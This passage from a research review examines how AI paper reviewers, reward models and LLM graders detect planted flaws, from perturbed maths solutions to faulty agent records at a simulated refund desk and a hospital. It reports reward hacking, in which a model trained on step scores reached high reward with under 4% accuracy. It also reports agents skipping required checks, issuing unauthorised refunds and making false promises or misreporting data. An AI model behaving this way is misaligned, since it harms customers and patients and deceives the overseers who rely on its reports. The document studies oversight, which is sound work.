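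The instructions can matter just as much. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and look up papers, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors after the one-sentence request and 61.0% with detailed instructions. After the one-sentence request, it read the paper and replied without writing any code. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the paper's mathematics and numbers, but it still never opened a cited paper, though it could have. It found 26.7% of the citation errors, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7%. So a reviewer that can check the evidence may not do so unless the developer makes the check compulsory.

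Alharbi's models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when also told to verify the paper's claims. With the ordinary prompt, they never caught a trend stated backwards, such as a paper saying accuracy fell with depth when its tables showed it rising. Their scores also hardly depended on the quality of the paper. Human reviewers had given clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear accepts 6.8, but without the papers' figures, the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2.

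### False alarms and missing information

In Litvak's test, the reviewers that caught more errors also tended to make more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. With less reasoning, it made 704 comments and caught 66. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and caught 52. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct, so we can't tell from the test which reviewer is the most accurate.

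Zubeldia and colleagues tested for false alarms by also having the systems review copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about these copies were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, with the leading systems wrong in 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other language models made most of these judgments. A person checked the matching of reviews to planted errors for only one paper, and did not check the false alarms.

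This differs from a false-alarm rate that measures the share of clean papers a reviewer flags. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, so it probably found something to criticise in nearly all of them. Many of those complaints may be fair, since real papers have faults, but a count of complaints therefore can't separate damaged papers from clean ones. To do that, the reviewer would have to give a verdict that depends on how serious the faults are, and neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much the planted errors changed a verdict.

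AI reviewers are particularly weak at noticing missing information. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, the authors might have run many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but no reviewer asked about this.

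Retracted papers would provide real errors instead of planted ones, but they have no error-free version to compare them with, and a reviewer with web access can look up the retraction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the lookup problem as a reason for planting contradictions, since a web search can't directly reveal an error the experimenter has just invented. The problem may be smaller without web access. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models running offline could rarely identify an article as retracted, even in prominent cases. That study tested memory, though, and there seems to be no 2026 test of how well current models find the flaws in retracted papers.

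### Critical papers and null results

None of the planted-error tests varied whether the paper's conclusion was welcome. There is some evidence on this from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, who simulated several rounds of review and revision at a conference. They noticed that the human-written papers that kept getting low scores were mostly about the failures and risks of AI, such as biased models or attacks that bypass safety training. They then paired papers of this kind with papers that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. All three AI reviewers scored the critical papers lower, on a scale from 1 to 10:

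- GPT-5.5 by 0.475 points
- Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.475 points
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.313 points.

In the simulation, a paper needed an average score of 6 to be accepted, and the human-written papers averaged between 5.4 and 5.7. A gap of almost half a point could decide whether many of them were accepted. Revision did not reliably raise scores. After five revisions based on the AI reviews, GPT-5.5's average score for the critical papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75.

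The comparison is weaker than a study that manipulates manuscripts because the paired papers differ in much more than their attitude to AI. It also assumes that the human reviewers treated both kinds of paper fairly. If they were generous to critical papers, some of the gap reflects their bias and not the models'. Li and colleagues suggest that developers train models to favour positive responses and that this preference carries over to reviewing, but did not test the idea.

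Negative language alone doesn't explain the gap. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in their abstracts received lower scores, but the relationship was reversed for papers written by a language model. Wording also affects scores in other ways. When Li and colleagues had a model rewrite 40% of the paragraphs in human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase is about half the size of the largest gap for critical papers.

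The AI reviewers also scored papers written by a language model 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human-written papers on the same topics. None of the experiments in the model's papers had been run, because the model had predicted the results to save money. The reviewers could not have known this from the text, which shows that careful reading offers little protection when a reviewer can't check the data.

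Critical papers differ from null results because they can report positive, if unwelcome, findings, such as a way to bypass a model's safety training. A test for positive-outcome bias would give AI reviewers versions of one paper with and without an effect, as Leopold's team did with surgeons. No such trial of AI reviewers seems to have been published. Similar experiments have varied other details. Alharbi varied the authors' affiliations and found no effect on the scores, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) varied the statement about how the authors had used AI. Dycke and Gurevych came closest by weakening some papers' results, but they left the conclusions unsupported, so those papers would have deserved lower scores.

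Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, gives a reason to expect AI reviewers to be biased against null results. More than 80% of published papers report positive results, so a model trained on them may be poor at recognizing sound but unsuccessful research. But the training text also contains many warnings about publication bias, so a model might have learned to make allowances for null results. Without a direct test, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

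## Reward models given altered questions and reasoning

Unlike an AI paper reviewer, a reward model usually returns only a score, with no comments that an experimenter can search for the planted error. To find out what the score depends on, researchers have edited mathematics problems and their solutions and compared the scores before and after. Mathematics suits this work because a program can check the final answers, and the reasoning comes in separate steps that are easy to remove, reorder or corrupt.

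### How a solution becomes a score

An outcome reward model reads a question *x* and a complete solution *y*, and returns an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct:

*r*(*x*, *y*) ≈ P(*y* is correct | *x*).

To train it, developers collect solutions with a label *z*, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. They then adjust the model to reduce the average of

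−*z* log *r* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *r*).

The training loss penalises confident mistakes most. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 if the solution is correct and 2.3 if it is not. The model's input includes the steps as well as the final answer, so it can learn to base its score on either.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a developer who wants to rank whole solutions has to combine the scores. Suppose an adult ticket costs £8, a child's ticket costs half as much, and the question is what two adults and two children pay. The solution below, shown with invented scores, reaches the right answer only because its two mistakes cancel out.

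| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| A child's ticket costs £4. | 0.98 |
| Two adults pay £18. | 0.15 |
| Two children pay £6. | 0.40 |
| Together they pay £24. | 0.90 |

The solution gets 0.90 if the last step's score counts for the whole, and 0.15 if the lowest step's score does. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) choose between these rules according to what each model learned to predict. They use the last score for the Skywork reward models, which estimate the chance of success at each step, and the lowest score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which is trained to detect the first error.

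The two rules would agree if each score were exactly the probability that the solution had no error so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that an error stays in a solution however many steps follow. Such scores could therefore never rise, and the last would always be the lowest. But a real model's scores can rise after a mistake, as in the example, and the last-score rule then leaves out the earlier low score.

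### Taking away the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran an early set of these experiments at the software company Salesforce. They tested two Skywork process reward models and two reward models based on Llama, one of which scored outcomes and the other steps. They altered what the reward model saw in six ways:

- removing the question
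- swapping it for the question from another problem
- replacing its numbers with random ones
- cutting the first half of the steps
- cutting the second half of the steps
- cutting all the steps and leaving only the final answer.

They first measured how much each edit changed the smallest Skywork model's score, up or down. Removing the question generally changed it least. Leaving only the final answer changed it much more, which is evidence that the model didn't base its score on the answer alone, although some of the change may have occurred because the model was given an unfamiliar kind of input.

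Xu and colleagues then checked whether the edits led the reward models to choose worse solutions. They used best-of-*N* selection, in which a language model writes *N* solutions to a problem and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly, averaged over four sets of problems. *N* was 16 for Skywork and 8 for the Llama models.

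| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| Question and second half of the steps | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |

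Skywork chose almost as well without the question (66.1%) as with it (66.5%). But judging whether a solution is correct requires knowing the question. If the ticket solution had started from an adult price of £6, every later step could follow from that price and the answer would still be wrong. A reward model that hardly needs the question must be relying mostly on whether the solution is consistent with itself. Xu and colleagues therefore concluded that these models check internal consistency rather than whether the reasoning solves the problem.

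The gap of 0.4 points is weak evidence by itself, because Skywork had added only 2.1 points. On two of the four problem sets, it chose slightly better without the question. Solutions also tend to repeat the facts they use, and a reader can often spot an arithmetic mistake without seeing the question. The Llama models had added more, so a difference would be easier to see. Without the question, their improvements shrank by 29% and 23%, so they did use it, though they could do most of the selection without it.

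When the question is swapped, every candidate solution is wrong, so a reward model that compared the solutions with the question should score them all near zero and choose more or less at random. The Llama models behaved roughly like this and did slightly worse than using no reward model. Skywork 1.5B kept about half of its improvement, which suggests that its scores depended only partly on the question.

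Replacing the numbers in the question changed Skywork's scores more than removing or swapping the question did. Xu and colleagues count this as another sign that reward models score solutions for consistency. But a solution that uses the old numbers is wrong for the new question, so a model that scored solutions for correctness would show just as large an effect.

### Mismatched questions and false assumptions

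In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues recorded the direction of each score change as well as its size. They started from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the errors, and used GPT-4o to produce thousands of altered versions. They calculated Δ*R*, the new score minus the old one, for a Skywork model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, each with 7 billion parameters. Some edits were neutral, such as rewording a step. Others should have lowered the score, such as swapping the question or adding an assumption that the problem doesn't support. In one example, the altered solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20.

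Rewording and changes of length moved nearly all scores by less than 0.1. When the question came from another problem, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. False assumptions, however, often lowered Qwen's score by a full point, though in many other cases they left it unchanged. They affected Skywork's score less overall.

The average score changes in the paper's appendix don't fit this account of the swapped questions. They are −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen, which would make Qwen stricter. Both versions imply that at least one model often accepts a solution to the wrong problem, but the worse model is different in each. For false assumptions, the average changes are −0.15 for Skywork and −0.78 for Qwen. If Qwen's score nearly always fell by one point or not at all, Qwen caught about 78% of the false assumptions.

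Skywork may have reacted only mildly because of what it learned to predict. An assumption that the later steps never use does not make the right answer less likely, so a model that estimates the chance of success should not lower its score much. ProcessBench also includes solutions that were wrong from the start. If Tiwari and colleagues kept these, some scores may have stayed unchanged because they were already low.

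Training on a process reward model's scores led to reward hacking. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition problems with those scores as the only reward, its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%.

### Edits that leave the solution correct

A reward model can also fail by changing its score when it shouldn't. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions to problems in mathematics, about half of which contained a planted error. They made three kinds of edit that were meant to leave a solution exactly as correct as before:

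- padding, which adds steps that only restate or recheck earlier ones
- reordering steps that do not depend on each other
- adding confident phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition".

They measured the correlation between the scores and whether the solutions were correct, which should stay the same. They also counted how many solutions' scores rose by more than 10%.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After padding | After reordering | Scores raised by padding | Scores raised by reordering |
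|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.297 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.346 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.114 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Confident phrases had less effect, raising between 2.8% and 13.9% of the scores. RLHFlow looks robust, but its scores had little to do with correctness even before the edits.

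Padding can raise a score through simple arithmetic. If a solution's score is the average *r̄* of its *k* step scores, and *m* extra steps score *r*ₑ on average, the score changes by

*m* / (*k* + *m*) × (*r*ₑ − *r̄*).

The four steps of the ticket solution average 0.61. Adding four steps that repeat the price of a child's ticket, each scored 0.95, would raise the average to 0.78 without fixing either mistake. Under the lowest-score rule, the added steps would not raise the score, as long as the original steps kept theirs.

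This may help explain why extra length had so little effect on Qwen in the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues. They used the lowest score, and they made existing steps wordier instead of adding new ones. They also treated changes within 0.1 as stable, whereas Shihab and colleagues would count a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 as inflation.

Meaningless filler reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so the model was not simply reacting to any added text. The results for reordering are less certain. Experts checked 500 altered solutions and found that reordering had spoiled 11.3% of the reordered ones. Shihab and colleagues removed the solutions that failed this check, but nobody checked most of the others, so some may have deserved a different score.

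Shihab and colleagues also gave the solutions to Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, and asked it to judge the steps. Its judgments' correlation with correctness was 0.340 before the edits, and none of the edits lowered it by more than 0.014. It was steadier than four of the five reward models under padding and reordering, but less accurate than those four on the unedited solutions.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

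The ticket solution has a right answer but wrong reasoning, and such cases best show whether a reward model checks the steps or rewards the conclusion. It is unclear how often language models produce them. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions written by a small Qwen model. In those with a right answer, 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that solutions to MATH-500, a standard set of problems, very rarely had a right answer with wrong reasoning or the reverse. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first counts steps, the second counts whole solutions, and the problems were different.

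Labels that depend only on the final answer can train a reward model to overlook these cases. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies another cause, which is that training data contains more correct steps than incorrect ones, since even wrong solutions often contain many correct steps before the first serious error. Models trained on this data tend to score plausible mistakes too highly.

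*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on two kinds of labels for whole solutions, one from a large process reward model and the other from a check of the final answer. Those trained on the process reward model's labels chose better solutions. The paper attributes the difference to the final-answer check accepting solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning.

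*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a direct test for this problem, called fallacy oversight, among its tests of language models that judge answers. The judge compares two answers that reach the same correct result, one more clearly than the other. A language model then rewrites the clearer answer so that its reasoning makes no sense but its result stays the same. The judge should now prefer the other answer.

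Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran this test in October 2026 on 500 pairs of answers. Besides language models, they tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The judges changed their verdicts in the following shares of cases:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo in 62%
- GPT-4o in 97%
- five language models from 2026 in 89% to 97%
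- eight typed decision models in 88% to 99%.

Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, because most of the tests in the set don't work for a model that scores one answer at a time. The fallacy oversight test would work, since it changes only the text of an answer. Typed decision models are the nearest substitute. Most are language models that developers have retrained to return probabilities, much as a reward model is typically a language model that returns a score.

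The test is very easy, which makes the high rates less impressive. In one problem, a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The spoiled answer brings in a parallel universe, unicorn horns and a dragon's scale before concluding, correctly, that the pen costs $1. A judge could reject this answer for its style without following the arithmetic.

The scoring also makes some judges look worse than they are. If a judge preferred the less clear answer both before and after the edit, its unchanged verdict counts as an oversight. GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the less clear answer in about 6% of the original comparisons, which could account for most of the 8% of cases where it did not switch.

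### Subtler flaws and larger graders

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested language models on flaws that are harder to see. They took problems with correct solutions and made one of four changes:

- deleting a necessary step
- shuffling the steps
- deleting a fact from the question that the solution relies on
- replacing the argument with a circular one.

The final answer stayed the same. Graders scored each solution from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 on an altered solution counted as noticing the flaw.

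| Grader | Flawed solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| 195 adults in the United States | 74.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

Fable 5 performed best of the nine language models. Each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain most of their failures. Each also marked down at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. Process reward models had similar trouble with the altered solutions, although they are trained to check each step.

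Comparing people with the models also requires their false-alarm rates, the share of sound solutions they marked down. People marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, so their paired discrimination was 74.5 − 16.9 = 57.6 percentage points. No language model marked down more than 9.5%, so Fable 5 scored at least 73.9 points and GPT-5 at least 42.1. People also had easier problems on average, so their lead over GPT-5 might shrink on the full set.

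Some graders may have noticed a flaw and considered it too small to matter. An experienced teacher might fill in an obvious missing step, for example, and people did little better than chance on solutions with a deleted step. However, graders had instructions to mark solutions down for such gaps. The language models were much better at catching circular arguments, which are the closest of the four flaws to the nonsense in the fallacy-oversight test.

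To test whether the right answer itself misled the graders, Sun and colleagues experimented on four models with freely downloadable weights. They replaced the internal activity that the right answer produced with the activity that a wrong answer produced. This reversed a substantial share of the verdicts, so the final answer was influencing how these models judged the whole solution. The models' written reasoning fits this result, since they often solved the problem themselves first and then checked that the answers matched. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution after crediting it with an equation it did not contain.

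These results only partly settle whether current graders share the weaknesses of the reward models that Xu, Tiwari and Shihab tested, which were openly available and had at most 8 billion parameters. The best graders of 2026 miss fewer flaws, and recent models do not seem to favor padded answers. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse of two answers, the five language models from 2026 hardly ever switched to it. When they padded the better one, its win rate fell by 10 to 19 percentage points. But none of these studies gave the newer models swapped questions.

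Nearly all of the evidence also comes from mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether models that learned to check mathematical steps can find errors in medicine, law or biology. The conclusion effect is also hard to measure in mathematics, because a problem usually has one right answer, so an unexpected answer is often wrong. An agent's data can legitimately support either conclusion, as the shop's sales figures could. There is already some evidence that graders rely too much on what agents write about their own work. *OSReward* (2026) found that models judging agents that operate computers relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

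## Graders given agent records with planted faults

An agent often has to follow a procedure as well as reach the right result. For example, a shop may require an eligibility check before every refund, because an agent that skips it will eventually pay a customer who doesn't qualify. Mohammadi tested whether graders notice such lapses by planting single faults in the records of a simulated refund desk. The graders gave one verdict on each run, whereas a process reward model scores every step.

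### The refund desk

The agent at the desk has seven tools, which let it look up customers, orders and refund policies, check eligibility, issue refunds, escalate cases and reply to customers. Under a written procedure, it must first verify the customer, then look up the order, then read the policy for the item, and then confirm eligibility. After that, it must refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate if the customer isn't eligible, and send a reply that claims only what the record supports.

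A fixed script, not a language model, produced the correct runs, and a program confirmed that each one followed the rules and ended properly. The runs cover six situations. In two of them a refund is due, either in full or minus a restocking fee, and in the other four the agent should escalate, for instance because the refund period is over or the order belongs to someone else.

Mohammadi made each faulty copy by changing one step of the script and running it again, so the simulated desk produced every result in the record. The desk's software doesn't enforce the procedure, so it will pay a refund that nobody has checked, as an ordinary payment system would.

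| Fault | What the agent does | Reply changed? | Right refund or escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | Yes |
| Invented item code | Asks for the policy of an item that doesn't exist | No | Yes |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | No | Only if the full price is due |
| Wrong amount | Refunds the order total despite a restocking fee | No | No |
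| Early stop | Sends a holding message and does nothing more | Yes | No |
| Invented promise | Adds a false promise to the reply | Yes | Yes |

The graders had 400 records to judge, 100 clean and 50 with each type of fault. Mohammadi knew where each fault was, so nobody had to label the records by hand.

### A refund without the eligibility check

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a €100 order and is owed the full amount. In the clean original, the agent follows the whole procedure, pays €100 and tells the customer so. In the faulty copy, the agent never checks eligibility but pays the same €100 and sends an identical reply.

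If two runs have the same request and reply, a grader that sees only those can't tell the runs apart, however capable the model or careful the prompt. Mohammadi used Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, as the grader and turned off the randomness in its answers. For all 151 such pairs in the main experiment, the model returned the same verdict, confidence and explanation for both records.

Yet this grader flagged 74% of the runs with a skipped check, because it often objected to refunds in general. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs in which a refund was due, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because the refund period was over, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to another customer. An agent can skip the check before a refund only if it makes a refund, so all the runs with this fault were of the type that the grader tended to flag anyway.

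### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty record with its own clean parent. Take *n* such pairs. Let *b*₁₀ be the number of pairs in which the grader flags only the faulty record, and *b*₀₁ the number in which it flags only the parent. Paired discrimination is then

Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*.

A pair adds nothing to Δ if the grader flags both records or neither, so Δ equals the flag rate on the faulty records minus the flag rate on their parents. A grader scores 1 if it flags every faulty record and no parent, and 0 if it flags every record or none.

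Of the faulty records with a skipped check, 34 had a parent among the 100 clean records. The reply-only grader gave both records in each pair the same verdict, so Δ = (0 − 0)/34 = 0. For the early stops, it flagged only the faulty record in 33 of 50 pairs and never only the parent, so Δ = 33/50 = 0.66. For the invented promises, it flagged only the faulty record in 10 of 50 pairs and only the parent in 2, so Δ = (10 − 2)/50 = 0.16.

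Mohammadi also gave the same model the full record, with instructions to check each step.

| Fault | Reply only: recall | Reply only: Δ | Checking each step: recall | Checking each step: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented item code | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Wrong amount | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
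| Invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

For the first four faults, where the reply stays the same, Δ measures the evidence effect. This effect was zero for the reply-only grader and as large as possible for the step-checking grader. The step-checking grader also flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, about 40% of the grader's flags would be false alarms.

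The reply-only grader flagged 61% of the faulty records and 33% of the clean ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. That gap overstates how well the grader detected faults, because refunds made up a larger share of the faulty records and the grader often flagged refunds whether or not they were faulty. Comparing each faulty record with the clean record it was made from reduces the gap to 16 points.

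Without the pairing, sorting the faults by their consequences also makes the reply-only grader look better at catching serious faults than it is. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of the others, but the paired figures are 0.39 and 0.05. Both paired figures come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

A grader's recall can change even when its input does not. When Mohammadi later reran the reply-only grader on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the grader's recall on the first four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero.

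### What the grader sees and what it is asked

The step-checking grader had more information than the reply-only grader, but it also had different instructions. To separate the effects of information and instructions, Mohammadi published predictions for all four combinations of the two, then tested them. This time, every faulty record had a parent record for comparison.

| Grader sees | Grader must | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
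|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When a fault left the agent's reply unchanged, no instruction could make up for hiding the agent's steps from the grader. When the grader could see the steps, its instructions did affect the result. A grader that saw the full record but was told to judge the reply caught all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount, 32 of the 50 invented item codes and only 6 of the 50 wrong tools.

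The drop from 1.00 to 0.69 is only partly a failure. This grader was instructed to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, and an agent that looks up an order twice may still send a good reply. If anything, the grader was stricter than its instructions, because it reported skipped checks even though the replies gave no sign of those either. Developers who want a grader to enforce a procedure should say so in the prompt as well as show it the steps.

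### Invented promises and a grader that flags everything

The step-checking grader was much worse at checking the reply against the record. Mohammadi drew the planted false promises from four sentences, about a replacement on its way, a cancelled subscription, a €10 voucher and a courier. The grader caught the voucher promise all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 records. Without the voucher promise, its Δ for this fault would have been about 0.02 instead of 0.18.

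In one case, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, but the record contained no subscription. The grader judged all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Of the grader's 41 explanations for passing a false promise, 39 discussed the agent's reply, and at least 11 mentioned the promise itself and accepted it.

Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost and didn't help, because the model usually made the same mistake each time. For 32 of the 42 false promises that the vote missed, none of the three verdicts flagged the run.

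Recall alone can be badly misleading. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the highest recall of any grader in the study (99%), but it flagged 397 of the 400 records. Its false-alarm rate was 100% and its Δ was −0.01. It still correctly named the faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it could often find the weakest step even though it could not tell when a run had no fault. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, so another might have worked better.

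### Limits of the refund desk

All these results come from one simulated desk and two small models. The faults are also simpler than real ones, because each faulty run has a single mistake, whereas an agent that goes wrong early may build on its error for many steps. In 75 of the records, the agent refunds the full price but its reply states the lower, authorised amount, because Mohammadi kept the reply from the clean run. A real agent would be unlikely to produce this mismatch, and a grader that reads the steps could notice it.

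Mohammadi therefore had Qwen2.5 run the desk itself for 60 requests. A rule-checking program found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops. The reply-only grader flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking grader flagged 6 and 4 respectively. The reply-only grader's flag rate was 46 points higher on faulty runs than on the others, and the step-checking grader's was 38 points higher, so the step-checking grader no longer had its big advantage. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the graders, and early stops are the easiest fault to detect from a reply. But in the seven faulty runs that the step-checking grader missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had settled the matter, which was unlike any planted fault.

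Real failures often leave evidence in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using AI tools to help label them. In most, the record already contained information that would have stopped the run if any agent had acted on it. So a grader that reads the steps should have evidence to find, though it may have to trace a long chain of consequences back to an early mistake.

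### Hospital and research agents

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied the same method to agents that work with electronic health records. The agents looked up test results and ordered drugs, tests and referrals in a simulated system containing the anonymised data of 100 real patients. Ghafouri planted 416 faults of eight types in the records of the agents' actions, such as a tenfold overdose, an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then judged these records. The table gives their averages when they had to examine each step.

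| What the graders saw | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Answer and tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Answer, tool calls and results | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| All of this and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The main result from the refund desk therefore holds for larger models and another kind of work. Graders that saw only the answer again flagged many runs without distinguishing good ones from bad. The benchmark's own automatic grader accepted all 38 runs with the skipped laboratory check, a fault that closely resembles the skipped eligibility check. The language models flagged 95% of these runs when they saw the full record.

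The hardest fault to detect was a misreported test result, where the agent states a value that contradicts the health record. Showing graders the agent's reasoning made this fault even harder to detect, lowering Δ by 0.18 to 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from graders that had passed a faulty run, and in nine the grader had noted that the value was wrong.

Neither size nor medical training guaranteed that a grader was safe. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none. Even the best grader would raise many false alarms in normal use. If 1% of runs were faulty, three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

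Graders do much worse when the task has no fixed procedure. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted faults in the work of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. The graders scored the original and the faulty version separately, and succeeded if the original got the higher score. The best success rates were

- 45.7% for faults in reasoning
- 54.5% for faults in the use of tools
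- 47.5% for faults in the final report.

These rates look worse than they are because a tie counts as a failure. One model scored 0% on reasoning, probably because it gave both versions the same score every time. But paired discrimination, unlike the success rate, subtracts the cases in which the faulty version scored higher, so a paired score could only be equal or lower.

Part of the problem was the length of the records. When the graders judged individual steps instead of whole runs, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. Both still missed more than 40% of these faults, so the perfect score at the refund desk was probably due in large part to its short records and explicit rules.

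*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes nine more ways to alter a trajectory, such as changing a tool's result, inserting a call to a nonexistent tool or cutting the run off halfway. Another repeats steps to make the worse run longer, which would show whether a grader rewards length. But the paper reports results only for ordinary text answers, so it is not yet known how graders respond to these trajectories.

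### Successes that break the rules

Planted faults show what a grader can detect, but not how often agents make such mistakes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for them in real runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. τ-bench counts a run as a success mainly if the database ends up in the right state. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read each run and answer six further questions:

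- Did the agent's actions follow the company's policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Had it really done what it said it had done?
- Did it report data correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A stricter measure of success multiplies all six answers by the original result, which is also 0 or 1, so a single "no" makes the measure zero.

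| Agent | Shop: original | Shop: strict | Airline: original | Airline: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes therefore involved at least one violation. The stricter measure also changes the ranking. At the shop, Mistral's model beats Kimi on the original measure but clearly loses to it on the stricter one.

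Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of cases, depending on the agent, so few of the reported violations were false. But these cases can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, including in its own runs, which it might have judged more leniently.

The figures also count minor and serious violations alike. A slightly wrong description of the baggage rules turns a success into a failure, as does an unauthorised refund. False statements about policies or data made up 35% of the airline violations by GPT-5, 65% of those by Kimi and 55% of those by Mistral's model. These statements appear in the agent's messages, but a grader has to compare them with the policy or the data to see that they are false. Qwen2.5 mostly failed to make that comparison at the refund desk.

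A narrower definition gives much lower figures. Ghafouri applied a fixed set of rules to 587 unaltered hospital runs that had passed the benchmark's grader, and only nine (1.5%) broke a rule. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the test result that justified the decision. In programming, *AgentLens* (2026) classed 10.7% of passing runs as "lucky passes", in which the agent reached working code through a poor process, such as brute-force trial and error. A poor process is less worrying than a broken rule, but passing the tests doesn't reveal either problem. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

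### False claims of success

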